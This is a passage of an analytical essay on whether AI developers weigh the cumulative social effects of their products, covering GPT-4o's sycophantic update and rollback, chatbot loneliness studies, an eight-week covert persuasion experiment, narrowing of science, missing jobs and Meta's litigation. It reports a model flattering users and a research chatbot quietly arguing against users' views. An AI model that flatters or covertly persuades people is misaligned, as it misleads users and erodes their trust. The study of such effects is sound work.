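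OpenAI tested the combined model as well as its parts before releasing it, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release tracked flattery. The A/B test made things worse because it measured what users liked. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Managers had to weigh this vague impression against good test results and happy users, and they chose to launch.

OpenAI already had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It later wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. The model's flattery therefore mattered more than it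 would have before, and a test of the model alone couldn't show that.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. It then added tests for flattery and promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user ratings looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models before release, give more weight to its expert testers, and announce even minor updates. In October 2025 it said it would also add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

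This is evidence that a company can make a diffuse social concern a reason to delay a release. But it took an embarrassing failure, and the problem was unusually easy to fix. Users could see the flattery within days, it came from a single product, and the company still had the previous version. Changes to scientific publishing can't be reversed that quickly.

### Company researchers who study society

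In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute, a research unit under Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models the American economy up to 2030. In the model, AI gradually takes over more mental work, which raises productivity but also pushes some workers out of their jobs, so that they must look for work in other occupations. The model calculates growth, wages, unemployment and workers' share of income from an assumed path of AI progress.

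Anthropic has modeled how AI could affect the economy. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by about a tenth of a point. In the extreme one, the economy grows at more than seven times its current pace, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) notes that the company doesn't claim to know which scenario is most likely. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets members of the public enter their own assumptions about AI and see the resulting economy. The company also runs an index of how people use AI at work and pays for outside research, according to Anthropic's *Economic research*.

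This study examines cumulative effects across the whole industry. Outsiders want such work. In July, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers had signed an open letter asking policymakers to make research on AI's economic effects a priority, Fortune reported.

The advice that accompanies the research is mainly for governments. "Policymakers should get ready to spend," Clark told NPR. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes better unemployment insurance if job losses are serious and new taxes if they become extreme. It adds that if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, policymakers will need to consider the pace of its rollout, for instance by giving firms a reason to manage displacement gradually. These proposals are reasonable, but a developer also influences that pace through its prices and release dates, and Anthropic's safety policy doesn't explain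 how a bad economic forecast would change either. Amodei has called for slower progress, though mostly because of acute dangers.

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI economists and academic colleagues, used automated tools to classify a large sample of conversations and found that more than 70% of use was unrelated to paid work. Few outsiders could have established this, but usage data doesn't show what happens afterwards.

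The company teams that study these effects seem to be small. In December 2025 The Verge counted nine people on Anthropic's societal impacts team, in a company of more than 2,000. The teams' independence is also uncertain, since the company they study pays them and can decide what they publish. That month WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms and that at least two members of its economics team had left partly for this reason. One economist who left had warned colleagues of a tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI said that the team's work was rigorous and that the company had expanded the team's scope.

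The research may still influence the companies' decisions. Executives may read it and quietly adjust their plans, and a model of the whole economy is too coarse to determine whether one release should come out in October or December. But while a safety tester who finds that an AI model can help build a bioweapon has a written procedure to follow, neither company has published one for an economist who finds that its products are closing off junior jobs.

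### What deployers check

Some of the best evidence on organisations that use AI comes from hospitals. In a survey of American hospitals, published by Nong and colleagues in Health Affairs in 2025, 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had checked it for bias. Many of these hospitals therefore hadn't made these checks even on their own systems. The figures are from 2023, before the recent wave of AI products, and practice may have improved since.

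Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have changed in the meantime, but the researchers examined the doctors' skills as well as the AI's accuracy. They did this as a separate project, and a hospital that checked only how well the AI performed would have missed the drop in detection.

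Employers' reviews of hiring tools are narrower still. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an audit comparing how often the tools select people of different sexes and races. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because an employer can decide that its software falls outside the rules and publish nothing. But even a perfect audit wouldn't show whether every firm that bought the tool was rejecting the same applicants, the problem Kleinberg and Raghavan raise.

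Schools have more reason than most deployers to care about effects that take years to appear. A school that adopts an AI tutor can follow its own pupils' results, but the chatbots that pupils use at home also affect those results. To separate the tutor's effects from those of the chatbots, the school would need to compare its results with those of schools that made other choices. A school district or an education ministry is in a much better position to do this.

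### What would count as proof

The most convincing evidence that a company takes cumulative effects seriously would be a release it changed because of such an effect. The closest example dates from February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

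OpenAI delayed a release because it was worried about the combined effect of many pieces of text, none of them very harmful alone. However, it was acting on a forecast about misuse of its own model, and it had no paying chatbot customers at the time. A similar decision about a profitable product, based on the effects the whole industry's products were already having, would be much stronger evidence that companies consider cumulative effects.

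A company would also have to show that the finding changed its decision. Developers postpone models for many reasons, including bugs and a shortage of computing power, and could easily claim afterwards that they were concerned about social effects. Suppose a developer had planned to release a research agent in October 2026, then saw arXiv's figures and limited how many papers each account could draft. Minutes from the time that recorded the original plan, the figures and the expected loss of sales would show that the figures changed that release.

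Critics can't prove their side from the companies' silence, because a firm may change its plans without announcing it. The outside assessors now working inside OpenAI could help if the company let them read its records of release decisions as well as test its models. If they read a year of those records and found that nobody had raised a cumulative effect as a reason to delay a release, the critics would have a strong case against OpenAI.

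## Can cumulative effects be foreseen and traced to products?

To consider the cumulative effects of its products, a company would need to detect those effects early enough to act on them and know roughly how much its own products contribute. Researchers have made progress in detecting such effects, mostly by following people for weeks or comparing millions of documents, but determining each company's share of an effect is much harder.

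### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unsurfaced roads. Congestion became the obvious problem only after whole cities had come to depend on the car.

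Unlike the early car makers, AI developers have usage data and can replace a model for millions of users within days, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update.

These advantages help less with cumulative effects, such as those of navigation apps. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, describe what happens when huge numbers of drivers take the shortcuts these apps suggest. Each driver saves time, but the traffic disturbs residents along the route, and somebody eventually has to pay for expensive road improvements. No individual could measure these effects until people had used the apps for several years and researchers had studied the results. The designers had plenty of data about journeys, but Bellenguez and colleagues point out that designers have little training in weighing such wider effects and no political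 mandate to do so.

The ability to change a product quickly also has limits. A developer can replace a model overnight, but it can't hire the junior staff its customers decided to do without, restore a doctor's lost skill, or withdraw a model that it has let people download. Rapid change also makes a product's effects harder to study, because a careful study may take a year or more, and by then most people are using something else.

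So Collingridge's dilemma is much weaker for a fault that appears within days in one product than for effects that spread gradually through schools, employers or roads, where it is nearly as strong as it was for cars. Collingridge advised relying less on forecasts and preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply.

### Following chatbot users

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran one of the few experiments long enough to detect gradual effects on users. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked, which made nine groups.

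On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end than at the start, but they also socialised less. Since everyone in the study used a chatbot, the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the holidays, caused these changes.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. This is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because participants chose how long to talk. The analysis adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but a later event, such as falling out with a friend, might make someone both feel lonelier and talk to the chatbot more. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who chat for hours.

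The researchers did randomise the voices. For the same amount of use, people assigned either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but these advantages faded among heavier users. A company that tested its voices only on light users would therefore have overestimated their benefits.

Anthropic has studied far more conversations, but assessed each one separately. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for conversations that might distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgment, or take over personal decisions, for instance by scripting every message to a romantic partner. A severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle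 carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones. But they analysed each conversation separately for privacy reasons, so they couldn't see effects build up in one person's life. A thousand severe conversations might come from a thousand people with one each, or from ten people with a hundred each, which would be a very different problem.

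They also examined conversations on which users sent feedback. The share with a moderate or severe risk seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released new models that month, but the mix of people sending feedback may also have changed, or people may have come to trust AI more. Even with the company's own data, the researchers couldn't trace the trend to a particular model. Users also gave the risky conversations more thumbs-up ratings than usual, so customer satisfaction would be a poor warning sign.

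### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A single conversation with a chatbot can be very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 18,978 conversations, AI was reliably more persuasive than people, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. But the effects of separate conversations may not add up, so even if one changes someone's opinion, a few dozen won't necessarily change it a great deal.

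Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot service with features like those of commercial ones, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

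The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the equivalent shifts would have been 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, although the effect of covert persuasion on the full set of three questions just reached statistical significance.

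The effect was small partly because many people never encountered the argument. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but 40% of the group still never encountered it. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, usually briefly.

Rarity doesn't explain the whole difference, though. The third of users whose habits offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but they changed their minds no more. Weekly surveys didn't clearly show the covert campaign's effect growing. Timing probably explains some of the difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. In a side experiment about social media, an effect of 0.168 standard deviations shrank to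 0.101 after three weeks. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would still be about six times that of the covert campaign.

A company therefore can't estimate a cumulative effect by multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations. That method would have greatly overestimated the effect in this experiment, and it might underestimate effects that spread between people, which the experiment couldn't detect.

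The experiment also covered only one issue, on which few Americans have firm opinions, and the instructions to the chatbot were deliberately gentle. A company could train a model to be more persuasive, but it would risk discovery. Even these gentle instructions made users somewhat more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that the powerful effects from these studies have not appeared in the real world. Velez and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because persuasive conversations rarely happen unless someone sets them up. Still, if chatbots had moved a whole electorate by one point, the shift would be very hard to detect because there would be few unaffected voters to compare with. Velez and colleagues note that an effect of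 this size could matter in a close election.

### Effects that appear only in the total

Some effects don't show up in any individual, so even a very long study of individual users would miss them. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories, and gave some of them access to ideas from an AI model. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative on average, but those stories were also more like one another, which someone who read only one of them could not have noticed. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites other experiments that found a similar loss of diversity in collaborative writing and brainstorming.

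Usage data can sometimes link such a loss to particular products. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes an analysis of real-world use of OpenAI's GPT models, which found "sudden but sustained drops in diversity" after new versions came out, although diversity rose in some periods.

Knowing which product people used may not help if all the products are alike. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites a study in which leading models from four companies made errors in chemistry and physics that had correlations above 0.8. The study attributed the similarity to shared training data. If that is right, scientists who switched to a competitor would keep making much the same mistakes, and a company that tested only its own model would not notice the overlap.

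*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* found that the range of scientific topics shrank by 4.63%, an effect that is also visible only when many papers are taken together. The researchers used a language model to place papers in a mathematical space where similar topics lie close together, then compared how much of that space was covered by batches of AI papers and batches of conventional papers. The AI batches covered less, but the later papers that cited an AI paper covered slightly more than those that cited a conventional one. The narrowing seems to have come from many scientists choosing the same data-rich topics rather than from any single AI paper.

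This doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Only 0.75% of the papers in the study used AI, and most of the evidence comes from older machine-learning methods, not chatbots. The study also can't establish that AI caused the difference. Two newer studies found similar patterns. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports that in most fields, the five most popular topics' share of papers is about 20 percentage points higher among papers that use AI than among the rest. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had AI agents generate 219,655 research ideas, which were more concentrated than human papers in the same areas.

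Studies of all papers since chatbots arrived have reached different results. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The diversity of topics hardly changed in physics and mathematics, and in computer science it began falling years before ChatGPT. In health and life sciences it appeared to drop sharply after 2022, but much of that drop disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licensing and authors' roles. Journals had been standardising their formats, which made papers appear more alike in the software's analysis.

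*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found signs that research broadened among 775,323 scientists, most of them biomedical. The average number of fields in which each scientist published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, and papers became less concentrated in a few topics. AI may not have caused this, because the scientists whose papers showed the most signs of AI writing were already more wide-ranging before 2023.

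These findings can all be true. Papers that rely on AI may cluster together while science as a whole spreads out, either because such papers are still a small minority or because chatbots help scientists enter unfamiliar fields. The claim that AI has already narrowed science overall looks doubtful. But the data ends in 2025, and Contaldi dated the surge in arXiv submissions to the following winter, so the newest AI agents may have effects that nobody has measured yet.

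### Who caused the missing jobs?

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and its partner RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. According to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs. The report named AI as a possible cause.

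The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed trend. From a hypothetical starting point of 50 million white-collar jobs, growth of 1.5% a year would produce about 55.5 million jobs after seven years, while growth of 1.2% would produce about 54.4 million. Lowering the assumed growth rate by 0.3 percentage points therefore reduces the estimate of missing jobs by about 1.1 million.

Even if the gap is real, several things besides AI could have contributed to it:

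- Many companies, especially in technology, hired more people than they needed in 2021 and 2022, and may have spent the following years correcting this.
- The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero to above 5% between March 2022 and July 2023, which hurt businesses that depended on cheap borrowing.
- Remote work may have taught employers that they could fill office jobs more cheaply abroad.
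- Some employers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, whether or not it could do it yet.

The timing suggests that AI did not cause the whole gap. White-collar employment began to fall in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was less than six months old and few employers had reorganised any work around it. AI could still have become a larger cause later.

Comparing different jobs within the same company can help separate these explanations, since interest rates and past overhiring affect the whole company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) made this comparison with American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. This is better evidence of an effect of AI than the national gap, but a company might also cut junior programmers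 first for other reasons. The finding also doesn't show which AI product was responsible.

Suppose that AI accounts for a third of the gap, or 500,000 jobs, and that five developers each have a fifth of the market. Dividing the total in proportion to market share attributes 100,000 lost jobs to each developer. But if one developer had never existed, most of its customers would have bought from the other four. If 90% of its effect on jobs would have happened anyway, its absence would have saved only 10,000 jobs. If all five developers calculated their effects this way, they would account for 50,000 lost jobs in total, and the other 450,000 would be attributed to none of them.

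Both figures are valid. The 10,000 is what one company could have prevented by acting alone, and the 100,000 comes from one way of dividing up the harm that the five caused together. The first figure might be even smaller for a single release. If a rival would have released an equally good model three months later, the release may only have brought the job losses forward by three months.

Courts have occasionally divided responsibility by market share. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed this for DES, a drug that had harmed the daughters of women who took it in pregnancy. Many daughters couldn't find out which company had made their mothers' pills, but the pills were practically identical, and there was good scientific evidence that the drug caused harm. AI products differ a lot, and an employer may use one company's software that runs on another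 company's model. A person who was never hired also can't easily show that AI was the reason. Market share could be a reasonable way to divide the cost of research or retraining, but it would be a poor way to determine which company caused a particular harm.

### Forecasting, monitoring and sharing data

People who want companies to "consider" cumulative effects may be asking them to forecast those effects, monitor them, or share data so that others can study them. A company might have a good excuse for failing to do one of these but not the others.

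A company that forecasts before a release, as Stilgoe and his co-authors want, will often be wrong about the size of the effect. Someone who relied on studies of single conversations would have badly overestimated the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. The company can more easily identify who might come under strain, such as arXiv's moderators. Its forecast is also more useful if it states in advance what would show the forecast was wrong, such as submissions growing no faster than before.

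Monitoring requires less foresight, but the company has to decide what to measure. Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, argues that most checks look at a single decision or moment, and so miss harms that build up through individually acceptable steps. Basir wants auditors to track how close a system is getting to conditions that society has ruled out in advance. At arXiv, auditors would compare the growing queue with what the moderators could handle, even though each new paper complied with the rules. The proposal is theoretical, with no data on how well it works, and it faces Collingridge's dilemma because someone has to know in advance which conditions to rule out.

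Companies can reduce this problem by measuring many things before a release, since nobody knows yet which will matter. The Polish colonoscopy study could detect a decline in doctors' performance only because it had results from before the AI was introduced. A company could also follow volunteers over months to see whether Anthropic's severe cases are concentrated in a few people.

However, other organisations hold much of the evidence. Employers have payroll records, schools have exam results, and archives have data on their queues. When developers share their own data, researchers can combine it with these records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, for example, used Anthropic's published figures on how people use Claude in different occupations. They found that the decline in young workers' employment was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, rather than to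 assist them.

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep individual conversations private, but researchers could learn a lot from weekly totals by occupation and type of task, especially if several developers used the same categories. Even if a company didn't foresee an effect or can't calculate its share of it, that isn't a reason to withhold totals it already has.

### A study that would settle the question about jobs

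Velez and colleagues assigned individual people at random, which is a very good way to learn what a chatbot does to its users but would be a bad way to learn what AI does to employment. Suppose 20 people apply for 10 vacancies, and researchers give half the applicants an AI assistant. If the assisted applicants get seven of the jobs, the trial will show a large benefit, since 70% of them found work compared with 30% of the others. But employers would have filled all 10 vacancies anyway, so the assistant changed who got the jobs without increasing employment.

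Economists have a better design for such cases. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues used it in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013) to study a program that helped young, educated jobseekers find work in 235 areas of France. For each area, they randomly set the share of eligible jobseekers who would be offered help, from none to all, and then chose the individuals at random. This let them compare people without help in areas where many others had it with people in areas where nobody did. They found that some of the jobs gained through the program would otherwise have gone to other jobseekers.

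A similar study could follow a new kind of AI product, such as an agent that does most of a junior accountant's work. Researchers would randomly choose when the agent became available in each region and what share of employers there could buy it. For two or three years, they would track hiring and pay at all employers in each region, including those without the agent. If total hiring fell in regions where more employers had the agent, the agent would almost certainly be the cause, because interest rates and the after-effects of the pandemic would be similar in the other regions. If hiring fell at employers with the agent but rose by as much at nearby employers without it, jobs would have moved between employers rather than disappeared. Researchers could also assign different developers' agents to different regions to see whether the effects depended on the product.

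All the developers of such agents would have to take part, or employers in the waiting regions would buy a competitor's agent. The results would still miss some effects, such as firms with the agent taking customers from firms in distant regions, or a shortage of experienced accountants 15 years later. Some employers would also have to wait for a useful product. But developers already hold products back from most of their customers to run experiments, as OpenAI does in its A/B tests.

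## Do incentives let a company act on what it finds?

If a developer ran that regional trial of its accounting agent and found that total hiring had fallen, its executives, staff and investors would have to decide whether to change the product, and most of them earn more when it sells. Social media companies have faced such decisions for longer than AI developers. Their record suggests that companies often make changes that cost them little, but make expensive ones mainly when courts or governments force them to. AI developers have held back models and paused training at some cost, though nearly always because of acute dangers.

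### Growth targets, shares and very large returns

Executives have growth targets to meet. In October 2025, according to The New York Times, the head of ChatGPT told OpenAI's staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by year's end. Wanting more users isn't improper, but a manager who has to reach that figure will struggle to argue for a change that sends lonely people away from the chatbot.

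Rivals' release dates add to the pressure. OpenAI announced the original GPT-4o in May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests into about a week, and that the company had sent invitations to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged the launch had been stressful. A study of how a product affects its users over several months wouldn't fit into that schedule.

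Many employees hold shares in their company, so they also lose money if it slows down. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the roughly 770 staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. While he was gone, it was unclear whether a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, would go ahead. Money was probably not the only motive, since many employees admired Altman and the board had explained itself badly. The board also hadn't said it was acting for safety reasons. But any board that wanted to give up a lot of growth would have to expect similar resistance.

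Shares can also discourage people from speaking out. In its exit paperwork, OpenAI threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after Vox exposed the practice in May 2024.

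Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* applies the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" and "voice" to Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher. Coxon warned in September 2026 that the leading developers were gambling with people's lives. Staff who stay keep their access and influence, while those who leave can speak freely. Unsold shares give staff a reason to choose a third option, staying and saying little, but those who have already sold enough shares to be rich can afford to resign.

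Venture investors depend on a few enormous successes. The investor Chris Dixon wrote in 2015 that, in one large dataset, about 6% of investments had produced about 60% of the returns, while around half had lost money. A fund might put $10 million into each of ten companies, of which six fail, three return the original $10 million, and one returns $300 million. If the successful company grew more cautiously and returned $200 million, the fund would receive $100 million less. If one of the failures were careful enough to repay its stake, the fund would receive $10 million more. The investors therefore want every company to grow as though it might be the big winner. If a company does more damage than it is worth, its investors can lose only the money they put in.

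This describes early investors better than recent ones. OpenAI was seeking private money in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so an investor who hoped for ten times their money would need the company to be worth $14 trillion. Recent investors might settle for much less, but they still need years of rapid growth to justify what they paid.

### When knowledge creates liability

A company can lose money just by finding out about a harm, because its own research may become the best evidence against it in a lawsuit. American courts can hold a company liable for harm it should have foreseen, but proof that managers knew about a danger and carried on makes the case much stronger and often allows a jury to award punitive damages.

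Suppose there is a 50% chance that a product causes a particular diffuse harm, and that fixing the harm would cost the company $40 million in lost sales. If the harm exists and the company never looked for it, the company expects to pay $20 million in damages. If it looked, found the harm and did nothing, it would expect to pay $100 million. A company that looks will therefore fix any harm it finds, which costs $20 million on average. A company that doesn't look pays only $10 million on average, so not looking is cheaper, even if looking is free.

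The law could reverse this. If a company that skipped the study had to pay $60 million for the same harm, it would pay $30 million on average, and doing the study would save it $10 million. So there is a practical reason, as well as Thompson's moral one, not to excuse chosen ignorance. But courts can do this only for harms that a victim can prove, and few people could prove that they weren't offered a job because of an AI product.

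Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, may have made a calculation of this kind. In November 2025 Reuters described court filings by American school districts about a 2020 project that Meta ran with the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project, and according to the filings, one employee worried that keeping the results quiet would look like what tobacco companies had done. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. That criticism is reasonable, since the participants knew they were giving up Facebook and may have expected to feel better, but it would also have been a reason to run a better study.

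### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that Facebook would show people more posts likely to start "meaningful social interactions", mainly with friends and family. He cited research on well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, based on internal documents, that the company had also been worried that people were posting and commenting less.

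The new system scored each post by the responses it was likely to receive. Before an adjustment for how close the people were, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30, whether it was friendly or hostile. A post expected to get 100 likes would score 100. One expected to get 20 likes, 5 angry faces and 4 long comments would score 165 and rank higher, with fewer than a third as many responses.

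Facebook's own researchers noticed the results and wrote that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told the company that they had changed what they published to suit the new system, and one Polish party's team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative. The effect was cumulative because it came from many parties and publishers adapting to the same rule.

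Managers took some of the researchers' advice. They removed a boost for posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares, but only for posts about politics and health. When staff proposed in April 2020 to remove it more widely, Zuckerberg declined. The manager who presented the idea wrote in a note that the company wouldn't go ahead if there was a "material tradeoff" with its measure of interactions, which was its main target. In September 2020 Facebook cut the value of the angry face to zero. The Washington Post reported that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before.

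Zuckerberg's caution may have been partly justified. Guess and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, randomly gave some users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. Those users spent much less time on Facebook, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. A company that switched everyone would have lost a lot of user time with no visible improvement in political attitudes. But the experiment changed the feed only for some users while politicians kept writing for the old ranking, so it couldn't show whether the Polish party would have become less negative if everyone's feed had changed.

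### The 2026 trials over harm to young users

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided the first of thousands of lawsuits by young people against social media companies. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said she had become addicted as a child. Platforms are mostly immune from claims about what their users post, so her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay and endless feeds. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her, and awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta has appealed, and Google said it would too.

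Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". This may well be true of a whole generation, for the same reasons that it is hard to say which AI developer is responsible for a missing job. But the jury only had to decide whether these companies had contributed substantially to one woman's problems, which is an easier question. A court can therefore sometimes deal with a diffuse harm by examining one victim at a time.

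The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe its platforms were, as MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reported. In August a judge added $567 million and told Meta to reduce addictive features and limit the hours people under 17 could spend on its platforms. The combined $942 million is about six days of Meta's 2025 profit of around $60 billion. Meta's shares fell by half a percent and recovered most of that during the day, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Meta said it would appeal this decision as well.

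A much larger case ended later that month, when Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the other terms, including a firm daily time limit for children, no notifications during school hours and limits on "like" counts. The payment is large, at more than a quarter of a year's profit, but the time limit may matter more. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, had testified that Meta put profit ahead of safety because it earns nothing from people who step away from the product. The time limit restricts how far Meta can act on that incentive, which the payment leaves in place.

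The second Los Angeles trial did not get past jury selection. Meta settled with both of the teenagers involved, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Snap, the last remaining defendant, did the same on 2 November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. Thousands of other suits are still pending, and the settlements leave open whether higher courts will accept the theory that won in March.

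The largest penalty came in a separate New Mexico privacy case. In October a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for deceiving users about their control over their data, in proceedings that began with the harvesting of Facebook profiles by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, arguing that Meta would change only if its share price suffered. Schuettler (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, reports that the shares were 2% higher after the announcement. The rise doesn't prove that investors considered $25 billion unimportant. They may have feared a bigger fine or expected Meta to win its appeal, and the company was due to publish its earnings that day. But because the shares didn't fall, it is harder to test the state's claim that a fall would make Meta change.

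These cases have made it more expensive for a company to ignore what it knows about young users. But the Journal published Meta's internal research on teenagers in 2021, and the large payments came five years later. An AI developer may replace its main product several times in five years, and the managers who chose a harmful feature may have sold their shares and left.

### AI companies in the autumn of 2026

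AI shares fell in the days after the heads of rival AI companies called for slower development in September. Shareholders may have disliked the prospect of slower growth, or they may have become more worried about the dangers the executives described. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't exploit it. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Martin adds that this puts strong market pressure on even those executives who sincerely want to go slower.

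The weekend before the shares fell, Altman had ruled out a public offering in 2026, citing safety and alignment work and calling this an "ill-advised moment" to list the company (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). Later that month he said that OpenAI would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". His statements suggest that he expects public shareholders to make such decisions harder. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI was making a sacrifice, because it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The company could therefore put off the scrutiny of the stock market without running short of money, and its new investors would also want growth.

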